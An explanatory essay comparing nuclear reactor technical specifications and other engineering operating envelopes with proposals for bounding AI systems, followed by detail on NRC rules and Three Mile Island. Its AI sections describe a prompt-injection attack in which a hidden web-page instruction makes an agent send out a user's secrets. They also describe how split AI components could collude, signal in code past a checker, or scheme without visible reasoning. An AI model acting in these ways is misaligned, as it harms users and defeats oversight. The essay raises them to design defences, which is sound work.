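# Reactor operating limits and aircraft envelope protection as models for bounding AI systems

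## What an operating envelope is, and why some want AI systems to have one

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown a system to be safe and in which its operator may run it. The idea is well established in industries where a failure could kill many people. In the United States, a nuclear plant's licence contains technical specifications, which list the limits within which operators must keep the reactor. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's flight computers stop the pilot from taking the aircraft outside the range in which it flies safely. Since 2024, several writers on catastrophic AI risk have proposed that AI systems should also run only within bounds that their developers have declared and backed with evidence.

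### An everyday example

A passenger lift's operating envelope is posted on a plate in the car, which gives a maximum load, say 630 kilograms or eight people. The ropes could hold several times the weight of the full car. The difference between the permitted load and the load that would break the lift is the safety margin. It allows for whatever the engineers got slightly wrong or could not know, such as a worn rope or a car that stops with a jerk.

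People often confuse the operating envelope with the design basis, which is the set of accidents and conditions that engineers analysed and built the system to withstand. A lift's design basis includes a broken rope, so a mechanical device clamps the car to its guide rails if it goes too fast. A broken rope is outside the envelope, because no building manager may run a lift in that condition, but the lift must still survive it. The collapse of the whole building is probably outside the design basis as well, so following the plate on the wall does not guarantee safety if that happens.

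A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without danger. For the lift, it is standing still with the brake on. Springs press the brake shut and electric current holds it open, so a power cut brings the lift to its safe state automatically. The passengers may be stuck, but they won't fall. For other machines, a safe state is harder to reach. A reactor goes on producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling, and an aircraft in the air cannot just stop.

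Three questions apply to any envelope: how it is defined and in what quantities, how the system is shown to be safe inside it, and what enforces it when somebody exceeds it. The lift's envelope is defined in kilograms and metres per second. Calculation, trial runs with weights in the car, and regular inspection show that the lift is safe within those limits. A load sensor, not the plate, enforces the weight limit by keeping the doors open and the motor off until somebody steps out.

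### Models and agents

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can attempt almost any task a user can put into words. The same model can draft a contract, repair a computer program and explain a blood test. These skills come from an automated training process, rather than from code the developer writes. The process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its results on a vast body of examples improve, and the developer then runs tests to learn what the model can do. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes general-purpose AI, which advanced dramatically in the last several years, from narrow-purpose AI, which had been advancing for longer. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can take actions as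 well as produce text. The tools matter a great deal for safety because a model that can do little harm in a chat window may do a lot with a company's passwords.

### Bounds on what a system can do

The comparison with older industries is most explicit in the work of ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In its plan, *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) set out the measures they think governments need to take to avoid human extinction. The first phase would prevent anyone, for twenty years, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks. It has four conditions: AIs may not improve other AIs, they may not be able to break out of the computing environment in which their developers put them, their general intelligence must stay below a limit, and there may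 be "no unbounded AIs".

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained that phrase in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode from the same month. In almost any high-risk branch of engineering, he said, the builders know in advance how the thing will fail and how much margin it has. He named nuclear power plants, aircraft and bridges. A bridge designer can calculate how many cars the bridge will carry before it collapses. AI developers, in his account, do not know before the end of a training run what a model will be able to do, and may still be finding new abilities a year after they have tested it. (Miotti also wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that comparison is about who inspects.)

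Miotti asks developers to state, before deployment, what a system will and will not be able to do under given conditions. He thinks this is easy for some systems. The maker of a network that looks for cancer in medical scans can point out that it was trained only on images, outputs only text and cannot run code, so it will not be able to hack anything. AlphaFold is similar, though Miotti grants that complete certainty is hard even there. The developer of a general model would have to cover each "capability of concern", such as help with biological weapons, but could choose the method. One method might be a technique for inspecting the model's internal workings. Another would be to guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not inferred the chemistry from the rest of the data. The second part of that guarantee matters most, and it is much harder to give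 than a list of what went into the training set.

ControlAI's later documents turn the condition into a licensing rule. Its policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* defines an unbounded AI as one without a safety case, meaning "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". Miotti's version concerned what a system is able to do, while the brief's concerns what it will do with abilities it may well have. The cancer-scan network passes on either reading. A general model that could help to design a pathogen, but whose developer argues convincingly that it never would, passes only on the second, and most of the systems that worry ControlAI are of that sort. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, ControlAI asks for a robust safety case "regarding their capabilities of concern", which fits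 either reading.

A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training), and would have to file plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. Data centres above 10^17 operations per second would also need a licence, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence. The American version would require that applicant to declare the purposes and sectors the model is meant for, which is the part of the scheme most like the plate on the wall of the lift. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law, and a safety board could order a shutdown.

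In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. He suggests that if nobody manages to slow AI down or to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe in time, the remaining option is to build systems whose effects people can reason about in advance. What he calls a Bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and there its effects obey constraints that rule out great damage.

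He pictures every AI capability as one dimension of a large space. Some combinations of capabilities are enough for catastrophe. A lower threshold marks the combinations that would deliver a good part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence. He calls the region between the two thresholds the Goldilocks Zone, and conjectures that systems inside it can deliver those benefits safely. These systems would have spiky profiles, very strong in some respects and weak in others.

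Because nobody can measure exactly where a system sits in that space, Mateusz adds interruptibility: people must be able to notice that things are going wrong and stop the system before the harm becomes unacceptable. The larger a system's possible effects, or the less certain its makers are about them, the stronger the assurance they need that they can interrupt it. So a developer's specification states how bounded and how interruptible the system's effects are, both inside and outside its domain. The bounds should be tighter outside the domain, where people have less control. The system counts as a Bounded AI if this specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage.

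Mateusz works through four examples, each with abilities that the system needs and abilities that it must lack.

| System | Required | Forbidden | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant that looks for drugs | Understanding the literature, designing tests on cells and organoids | Persuasion, copying itself to other computers | A trusted outside party checks each experiment before it runs |
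| Assistant built into an operating system | General computer skills | Getting around safety measures, communicating freely with the internet | More checks as the tasks get riskier |
| Software-writing agent | Software engineering | Improving itself, copying itself out, planting backdoors | Formal proofs or very extensive tests |
| Surgical planner for a robot | Plans that obey constraints a human can read | Understanding its simulator well enough to break it | Rehearsal on a digital model, with a human surgeon for uncertain cases |

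The laboratory assistant is the most convincing of these, because a chemist's skills do not include persuasion and one can imagine training a system in chemistry without training it to persuade. The software-writing agent is the least convincing, because a program that writes good software has most of what it needs to write a backdoor. Mateusz calls this a high-risk domain, one in which the useful capabilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, and says that such domains are common. He also rules out domains that people understand too poorly to bound, such as the automation of AI safety research (apart from subtasks that people can reliably check).

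### Bounds on how the parts fit together

Even if one model cannot be good at software without also being good at backdoors, a designer can still divide the work among several components. The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, June 2026) takes this approach. It defines a bounded agent as one with limits on its information, computation, authority or affordances (the actions open to it), and a bounded multi-agent system as a set of such agents with designed interfaces between them. One component plans, others retrieve documents, write code or check the results, and another acts under controlled authority.

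The safety argument relies on the fact that many harms need several ingredients at once. Hyland and colleagues use the example of private data theft. Suppose an agent can read a user's mail, browse any web page and send messages. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that makes the agent send out the user's secrets when it processes the page. A designer can instead split the three functions among three components. One reads mail and produces only restricted summaries, one browses in a sealed environment, and one sends messages but receives only approved text, with a checker between them. The attack is still possible, but it has to cross an interface where people can log, filter or block it.

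The developer would declare a contract for each component, stating that inputs of class X must produce outputs of class Y. Testing a component against its contract is much less work than certifying everything a general model might do. An auditor can examine the component, and an owner can revoke its permissions. Enforcement happens at the interfaces, where an action may have to wait for approval.

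Hyland and colleagues are candid about the gap in this. If the components satisfy contracts P₁ to Pₙ, and G is the property wanted of the whole system, then in general

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

Every component can meet its own guarantee while the system as a whole does harm. An agent may pass forbidden information in coded form through a permitted channel. Agents with similar training may collude, or share a blind spot that leads the checker to approve the generator's errors. A system may also use delegation to reassemble a combination of abilities that its designers split up. Composition theorems would close this gap by proving that local guarantees still hold when components route work to one another. Hyland and colleagues list these theorems as an open problem and say that without them modularity is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee. They also list benchmarks that would compare a divided system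 with a single model on equal budgets. Until somebody runs those, any estimate of how much performance is lost by dividing the work is a guess.

### Objections on feasibility and cost

The most basic objection is that general models are attractive because they are not narrow, so a ban on unbounded systems may amount to a ban on general ones. The podcast's host suggested to Miotti that "unbounded" just means "general". Miotti disagreed. He thinks that general systems can in principle be bounded and that nobody has yet done it, though he conceded that it would be very hard at the far limit of superintelligence. Much of his own account gives reason to doubt that it can be done soon. He said that there is no unit of intelligence, and that the field is roughly where physics was before anyone could measure temperature. Developers can predict that ten times the computing power will give a stronger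 model, but not which abilities will appear. His answer is that the twenty years are partly for building that science.

Mateusz offers evidence that separation is possible, mostly from the unevenness of the models of early 2025. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. These models are now several generations old, and their gaps were accidental, not chosen by a designer who could rely on them. Mateusz himself questions whether the Goldilocks Zone exists and how stable a system's place in it would be. He also notes that a capable enough system might scheme without leaving a visible trace in its written reasoning.

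The sharpest complaint about the burden of ControlAI's plan concerned another of its conditions, the ban on AIs improving AIs. A reader commenting on the launch post thought the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and preferred a plan built on the other three conditions. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and exempts ordinary handwritten software. That exemption does little to narrow the ban, since, as another commenter pointed out, nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. In the podcast, Miotti left borderline cases to the courts.

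He also faced the objection that a worldwide ban would require authoritarian control. He replied that people already accept that nobody may build a nuclear weapon at home, and that if dangerous AI spreads before a ban, the surveillance needed later will be far worse. He did not deny a trade-off between speed and safety.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that the single model is the wrong thing to regulate, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. It also argues that rules on uses impose compliance costs on users and deter them from adopting the technology. Both objections apply to ControlAI's scheme, which licenses the training of models and the applications built on them, although automatic approval for applications with no significant gain in capability would weaken the second. The first does not apply to Mateusz's specification,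 which covers the joint system, including tools and human oversight.

Mateusz considers why anyone would hold back by comparing Bounded AI with Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "Tool AI", which would recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. Critics of Tool AI said that developers would bend the rules because agents are more useful, and that a fuzzy definition would help them do it. Mateusz believes that Bounded AI mitigates this problem because it permits agents and restricts only their domain. A commenter on his post objected that a world reasonable enough to stop at bounded systems would not be rushing ahead in the first place. The commenter added that convincing the leading laboratories would not be enough, because many others would soon be able to build dangerous systems. The reply was that how people weigh the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is already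 in wide use, and that perhaps this can be changed, though not easily.

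## Technical specifications of a US reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US reactors, approves each plant's technical specifications. They cover pressures, temperatures, the equipment that must be working, and tests. For most limits, they also list what operators must do when the plant does not meet the limit and how many hours they have to do it.

The examples here come from pressurised water reactors, the type Westinghouse designed. Uranium fuel sits in long metal tubes called cladding. Water flows past the tubes under enough pressure to keep it from boiling and carries the heat to a separate circuit, where other water turns to steam and drives a turbine. Dropping control rods into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds, which is called a trip. Pumps must then keep removing the heat that the fuel still gives off. Three barriers stand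 between the radioactive material and the public: the cladding, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building around them.

### What the specifications must contain

*Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1968 and lists what a reactor's technical specifications must contain. Its categories include safety limits, automatic settings, limiting conditions for operation, surveillance requirements, design features and administrative controls.

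A safety limit is a bound on a process variable, such as pressure, that protects one of the physical barriers. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, operators must shut it down. The owner must notify the NRC, find the cause and record what it has done to prevent a repeat. The owner may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it. By contrast, the AI developers that paused work on their models in 2026 set their own terms for resuming.

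A limiting safety system setting is the value at which an automatic device acts. Engineers must choose it so that the device corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. If the plant's operator finds that the automatic protection does not work, it must take "appropriate action", which may mean shutting down.

Most of a plant's technical specifications are limiting conditions for operation, which set the lowest capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. When the plant does not meet one, operators must either shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. If a pump breaks, they usually have a limited time to carry out the remedy, whereas breaking a safety limit always leads to a shutdown.

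A designer could write a limiting condition for every valve in the plant, so the regulation requires one only for items that meet at least one of four criteria.

| Criterion | Example from a Westinghouse plant |
|---|---|
| Instruments that warn the control room of serious damage to the coolant system's walls | Leak detectors |
| A variable, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point | Coolant pressure, temperature and flow at power |
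| Equipment on the main path by which the plant survives a design basis accident | Emergency core cooling pumps |
| Equipment that experience or probabilistic risk assessment has shown to matter to public safety | The panel for shutting down from outside the control room |

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the chains of failures that could damage the core and estimate how likely each one is. They can use it to identify equipment that the standard accidents do not involve.

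Early plants each had custom specifications, and according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* (2013), a training text, plant staff and NRC inspectors interpreted them in very different ways. The NRC started issuing standard versions in the 1970s. It set out the criteria in a 1993 policy statement and made them binding in 1995, but licences issued before August 1995 do not have to be changed to meet them. Many owners have moved items that meet none of the criteria into a separate manual, which they can change without the NRC's approval. Fire suppression systems were removed from the specifications in a similar way, though other controls named in the licence still cover them.

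Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show the plant still meets its limits. A plant that fails a test does not meet the corresponding limiting condition, even if nothing has gone wrong in service. Design features are characteristics that would affect safety if altered, such as materials and the spacing of stored fuel or other aspects of geometry. Administrative controls cover the organisation, including staff qualifications, procedures, audits and reports.

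### Deriving the limits from the safety analysis

Section 50.36 requires the specifications to be derived from the safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant and calculates the course of each design basis accident. In an example from the NRC's training manual, the analysis for a boiling water reactor uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), so the specifications set the same limit.

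An engineer who calculates the effect of a broken pipe has to assume how hot the coolant was at the start, which pumps came on and how quickly. The result applies only to a plant that matches those assumptions, so the assumptions become limits. For example, an analysis may assume that an emergency diesel generator delivers power within ten seconds of the signal to start. The NRC's template, *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (NUREG-1431, 2021 edition), therefore requires operators to show every 184 days that each diesel reaches the right voltage and frequency within ten seconds. These figures are samples, and each plant substitutes its own.

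Engineers also use pessimistic assumptions. The shutdown margin is the amount by which the control rods can hold the core below the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. To calculate it, engineers normally assume that the most effective rod is stuck outside the core.

The fuel limits depend on statistics. Small bubbles forming on the cladding carry heat away well, but if the fuel gets too hot, a film of steam covers the tube and insulates it. The cladding then overheats and reacts with the water, which weakens it. Engineers track this by dividing the heat flow at which the film would form by the actual heat flow. The film would form at a ratio of 1.00, and the template's sample limit is 1.17. The Bases, the companion volume of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) that explains the reasoning, gives the standard as at least a 95 per cent probability,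 at a 95 per cent confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod avoids the film. The gap between 1.00 and 1.17 allows for scatter in the experiments behind the formula.

One limiting condition tests the analysis behind the other limits. The core's measured reactivity, or how readily it sustains a chain reaction, must stay within 1 per cent of the predicted value. Operators check it after each refuelling and then about once a month at full power. If the gap is larger, they have seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis and decide whether the reactor may keep running. The larger gap means that the calculations behind the other limits may be wrong, and the plant must respond as it would to a broken pump, even if there is no immediate danger.

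### Coolant pressure

If the coolant pressure gets too high, it could burst the vessel or the pipes, which form the second barrier. To protect against this, the reactor has a series of devices that act at successively higher pressures. The trip and the safety limit in the table are the template's sample values, and the other settings are typical of Westinghouse plants.

| Pressure (psig) | What happens |
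|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,335 | Power-operated relief valves open and let out steam |
| 2,385 | The reactor trips automatically (limiting safety system setting) |
| 2,485 | Spring-loaded safety valves open; this is also the design pressure |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |
| 3,110 | Test pressure, applied with water before the first fuel goes in |

The safety limit comes from an engineering code. The coolant system's design pressure is 2,500 pounds per square inch absolute, a measure that includes the pressure of the atmosphere and is equal to about 2,485 psig. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code allows the pressure in the vessel to rise briefly to 110 per cent of the design value. The pipes and valves come under a different standard, which allows 120 per cent. The NRC uses the lower figure:

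1.10 × 2,500 = 2,750 psi absolute ≈ 2,735 psig

The builder has tested the whole system at 125 per cent of design pressure, so a new vessel would not be expected to burst at 2,736 psig, just above the limit. The NRC nevertheless warns in its Bases that exceeding the limit may cause the coolant system to fail immediately. When the limit is exceeded, the vessel may have been in service for decades, and the pressure may still be rising.

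The trip is set well below the limit because sensors take time to respond, their readings can drift between calibrations, the rods take time to fall, and the fuel keeps heating the water afterwards. The trip stops most of the heat at its source, while the safety valves remove steam that is already there, so the valves can still protect the system if the trip comes late. The valves are set to open 100 psi above the trip, so they usually don't have to open. This reduces the risk of a valve opening and failing to close, as a relief valve did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

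Engineers size the safety valves by calculating what happens if the turbine suddenly stops taking steam and the reactor does not trip as a direct result. They assume no operator action and no help from the power-operated relief valves, the spray that cools the steam, the system that dumps steam past the turbine, or the normal reactor controls. The pressure must still stay below 2,735 psig. That equipment would probably work, so the real margin is larger than calculated.

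Technicians must keep the trip near its set pressure. The sample setting is 2,385 psig, and readings up to 2,396 are allowable. If a technician finds the setting outside a predetermined tolerance, the plant must check that the instrument is working properly before returning it to service. The technician must also reset it close to 2,385 so that small drifts do not add up from one test to the next.

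If the pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to bring it down and stop the chain reaction. If the reactor is already shut down, they have five minutes to lower the pressure, because cooler steel is more brittle. Cooling the plant is usually part of reaching a safe state, but the specifications do not require further cooling here because it would increase the danger by adding thermal stress to metal already under too much pressure.

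### One diesel generator out of service

The pumps that cool a shut-down reactor need electricity. The standard Westinghouse plant has two connections to the power grid and two diesel generators, and each diesel supplies one of two duplicate sets of safety equipment. The limiting condition requires all four sources to work.

Suppose that at noon on a Monday, the senior operator on shift determines that one diesel is inoperable, meaning that it cannot do its safety job. Even a diesel in perfect order is inoperable if it has lost the cooling water it needs. The clock starts when the operator makes this determination.

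| Hours | Time | What operators must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 13:00 | Checked that both grid connections are live, and then again every 8 hours |
| 24 | Tuesday noon | Shown that the other diesel does not have the same fault, or started it to prove that it works |
| 72 | Thursday noon | Repaired the first diesel |
| 78 | Thursday 18:00 | If the repair failed, stopped the chain reaction (hot standby) |
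| 84 | Thursday midnight | Cooled the reactor to between 200 and 350°F, or 93 to 177°C (hot shutdown) |

The early checks are needed because losing one diesel makes the plant rely more on the grid and on the second diesel. If the first diesel stopped because of contaminated fuel, the second may have the same fuel in its tank. Operators must also look for other equipment outages that overlap with the loss of the diesel. For example, a cooling pump on the second diesel's side may be out for maintenance while its twin, on the first diesel's side, has lost its emergency power, so neither pump would run if the grid failed. Operators then have four hours from discovering this overlap before they must treat the twin pump as inoperable too, which usually starts a much shorter time limit.

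The time allowed for repair shrinks as the plant loses more power sources. Operators have 72 hours if one grid connection or one diesel is out, 24 hours if both connections are out, and 12 hours if one connection and one diesel are out. If both diesels are out, they have two hours to restore one, even though the grid is still working. If the grid then failed, the plant would have no ordinary source of alternating current.

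Nobody can write a clock for every combination of failures. A default rule, limiting condition 3.0.3, covers the rest. It applies when operators have run out of time and no other instruction fits, when the specifications contain no action for the plant's condition, or when an action sends them to it directly. The loss of three or more of the four power sources sends them there at once. Suppose that both diesels are out and a storm brings down one of the grid connections at noon on Monday. Operators must:

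- start preparing to shut down by 13:00;
- reach hot standby by 19:00, 7 hours after the loss;
- reach hot shutdown by 01:00 on Tuesday, after 13 hours;
- reach cold shutdown, with the coolant at or below 200°F, by 01:00 on Wednesday, after 37 hours.

The NRC's Bases explain that the first hour lets operators plan and warn the grid's controllers that a large power station is about to disconnect. The later hours let them cool the plant slowly, which limits stress on the metal and the chance of another upset while equipment is unavailable. If operators repair enough along the way, they can stop the shutdown and return to power. The default rule does not apply in a few cases where a shutdown would not help. For example, if the water over stored used fuel is too low, the right action is to stop moving fuel, whatever the reactor is doing.

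The template also prevents some abuses of the time limits. Suppose a pump fails and must be fixed within seven days, its twin fails on day six, and mechanics fix the first pump an hour later. The second pump's limit still runs from the first failure, with at most 24 extra hours. In its worked examples, the NRC acknowledges that operators could alternate between different faults and run indefinitely without ever having everything working. The time limits alone would not prevent this, so plants need administrative controls that cap the total time.

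Regular tests help find the faults that start the clocks. Under the template's standard schedule, operators start each diesel every 31 days and run it under load for at least an hour. Every 18 months they simulate a loss of the grid and run each diesel for 24 hours. Every ten years they start all the diesels at once, which could reveal a fault that appears only when they run together. Operators may extend most intervals by a quarter. If they discover a missed test, they usually have at least 24 hours to do it before they must declare the equipment inoperable, as long as they reasonably expect the equipment to pass.

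### Completion times calculated from risk

The 72 hours allowed for a diesel is fixed, whether the rest of the plant is in perfect order or has several minor faults. A plant can instead adopt a programme that calculates the time from its own risk assessment. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, developed this method in its guideline 06-09.

Core damage frequency is the estimated number of times a year that the plant would suffer core damage. It rises when equipment is out of service. The plant may run in that condition until the extra risk adds up to a set amount:

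allowed time = permitted added probability of core damage ÷ rise in core damage frequency

The permitted amount is normally 0.00001, or one chance in 100,000. A second calculation, for accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early, uses a limit ten times lower, and the shorter of the two times applies. The time can never be more than 30 days. Suppose that the loss of one diesel raises the core damage frequency by 0.0002 a year:

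0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 per year = 0.05 years ≈ 18 days

Over the standard 72 hours, the same fault would add about 0.0000016 to the probability of core damage. The calculated time allows about six times as much added risk for this repair. If the fault raised the probability of core damage by less than about 0.00012 a year, the formula would give more than 30 days, and the cap would apply.

The allowed time changes with the plant's condition. Suppose that on the fifth day a pump also fails, and the rise in core damage frequency goes from 0.0002 to 0.001 a year. The first five days have used up about 0.0000027 of the permitted risk of 0.00001. The remaining 0.0000073 lasts less than three days at the new rate, so the plant has under eight days in all instead of 18. Staff must do this calculation before any planned change. After an unexpected failure they have 12 hours to do it, or the action's ordinary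 completion time if that is shorter. They also may not use the method to deliberately take every duplicate of a safety system out of service.

A fixed time does not respond in that way, and this is the best argument for the method. The method's weakness is that its result depends on the plant's risk model. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, write that the first large assessment of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975, used uncertain data on equipment reliability and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. Models have improved greatly since then, but an overlooked cause still makes the calculated time too long, and the error is not visible in the result. The 30-day cap guards against this because it does not depend on the model. NRC inspectors also check the calculations and, according to the NRC's inspection manual,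 rate a mistake by how much added risk the plant failed to count.

In 2013 the NRC's training manual reported that the industry had tried out the method but no utility had adopted it. By 2021 the standard Westinghouse template included it as an option for the diesel and many other items.

### Enforcement and permitted departures

The trip and the safety valves work automatically, but only people can enforce a 72-hour time limit. The main check is that plants must report on themselves. Under the NRC's long-standing reporting rules, a plant that starts a shutdown required by its specifications must call the agency within four hours and file a written report within 60 days. A plant must also report that it ran in a way its specifications prohibit, even if it discovers this months later.

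The NRC can check those reports independently because it stations full-time resident inspectors at every operating plant. They can enter the control room and compare the logs with the state of the equipment. The agency can issue violations, fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. But inspectors see only a sample of what happens. Damage in a place that nobody inspects can continue for years while the paperwork is in order, as it did on the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

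Owners who think a limit is wrong must apply for a licence amendment, with a supporting analysis. NRC staff review the application, and the public gets notice and can request a hearing. This is slow and expensive, so the industry prepares generic changes that the NRC can approve once and many plants can adopt. The delay and expense also give owners a reason to move material out of the specifications and into documents they control. That saves the NRC from reviewing trivial changes, but the agency gives up its veto over whatever has moved.

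When a plant has no time for an amendment, its owner can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion, in which the agency agrees not to enforce a limit for a short, stated period. If the mechanics in the diesel example needed 80 hours instead of 72, the owner would have to show that the extra hours add little or no risk, for example because a forced shutdown would be riskier than finishing the repair. The limit itself does not change, and the NRC can investigate the cause of the problem.

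In an emergency, operators may depart from the specifications without outside approval. Section 50.54(x) of the regulations allows reasonable action that breaks a licence condition if public safety needs it immediately and no action within the licence that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the plant must report it to the NRC, normally within an hour. The specifications are based on accidents that engineers analysed in advance, so without this provision, operators facing an unanalysed accident might have to choose between obeying the licence and protecting the public.

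### Part 53 and the 2026 proposals

Section 50.36 is written for plants much like the ones already running. Many new designs use gas, molten salt or liquid metal as a coolant, and some run at close to atmospheric pressure, where a safety limit on coolant pressure may mean little. Part 53, added to the Code of Federal Regulations in 2026, is a licensing framework for commercial reactors of any type. Its counterpart to section 50.36 is section 53.710, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*.

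Section 53.710 keeps the limiting conditions, surveillance requirements, design elements and administrative controls of Section 50.36, and repeats almost word for word the rule that operators must shut down or follow a permitted remedy. In place of safety limits and automatic settings, it has limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems, and operating limits that, if exceeded, could stop the plant from performing a required safety function. It also does not require the NRC's permission to restart after the plant exceeds one of these limits, although the agency could write that requirement into an individual plant's specifications.

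Part 53 also changes the rules for equipment that matters to safety but is not part of the official defence against design basis accidents. Under section 50.36, such equipment goes into the specifications if a risk assessment shows it is significant. Limiting conditions under Part 53 cover only equipment classed as safety-related. The owner manages the rest through its own control measures and must specify who may change the plant's configuration and how.

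In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much larger change, a 553-page rule covering the life of a plant from siting to decommissioning. The proposal carries out Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the proposal's 17 main provisions, none of which amends section 50.36, though a rule this long may contain minor edits to it. As of July 2026, section 50.36 had last changed in December 2024. Public comments on the proposal closed on August 31. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

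The proposal would still affect technical specifications because it changes the analysis they are based on. It would add a definition of "design basis event" that focuses on credible, realistic risks. Two of the four criteria for limiting conditions refer to design basis accidents or transients, so if future applicants analyse fewer of these, they may need fewer limiting conditions. The proposal would also amend section 50.59, which governs the changes an owner may make without asking the NRC. Owners could use numerical risk results to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk. Those with an approved programme for checking their methods of analysis could also make changes to those methods that now need the NRC's review.

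The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the present rules are out of date. In the NRC (2026) announcement, he said the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" so that companies can build reactors sooner. The agency estimates the changes could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. It also cites the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose builders had to seek approval for some design changes that may not have mattered to safety. Nieh describes many of the new rules as optional routes, and says the exemptions new designs now need are inefficient and unpredictable. The complaint is reasonable for salt-cooled reactors, whose designers have to ask for exemptions from rules about high-pressure water.

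Guerra and Khlaaf, whose report came before the July proposal, oppose the direction of these reforms. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to drop long-established safety practices without tested replacements. One of these is the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, which the NRC proposed to remove in a separate rule on the same day in July. They also object that the executive order makes the NRC less independent. This matters for technical specifications because enforcement discretion, licence amendments and permission to restart all rely on the NRC's willingness to refuse. Their forecast that the public will face more radiation is harder to assess, since no plant has yet run for long under the new rules.

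Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise the use of language models to draft licensing documents, which some AI companies and nuclear firms have begun to promote as a way to save time. They say that the purpose of licensing is for people to reason about why a plant is safe, and that generated text will not achieve this. The objection is strongest for the safety analysis report, where a small error, such as overstating how quickly a pump starts, would carry through into the operating limits. Operators could then stay within every limit and still run the plant outside the conditions shown to be safe.

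## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Davis-Besse: reactor limits that were broken or missed

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was violating its technical specifications when the 1979 accident began, but the violation caused little of the damage. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators ran the reactor far below a required margin without knowing what the margin was for. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio leaked coolant through its reactor vessel for years in violation of its licence, and nobody found out until 2002.

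### Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. Three Mile Island Alert, a local citizens' group, has reprinted the official narrative of the first day in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March, with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators began to stop. The turbine shut down within two seconds, and the reactor tripped a few seconds later. Emergency feedwater pumps started, as they should have, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve on each of the two supply lines was shut.

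The licence did not allow the plant to run with those valves shut. Technicians had closed them for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them, but investigators could not confirm this. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Staff made no systematic check of the valves when shifts changed. A supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

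President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) concluded that the eight minutes without feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome but added to the operators' confusion.

A coolant leak destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. When the feedwater stopped, the coolant pressure rose and a power-operated relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, so when the signal stopped, the operators believed the valve had shut. Coolant escaped for two hours and 22 minutes.

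Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut them back because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The pressuriser is a tank connected to the coolant circuit whose cushion of steam controls the pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill up. In most upsets a high level means that the reactor has plenty of water, but with a hole at the top of the tank, the level can rise while steam collects elsewhere in the circuit and the core runs short. About half of the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

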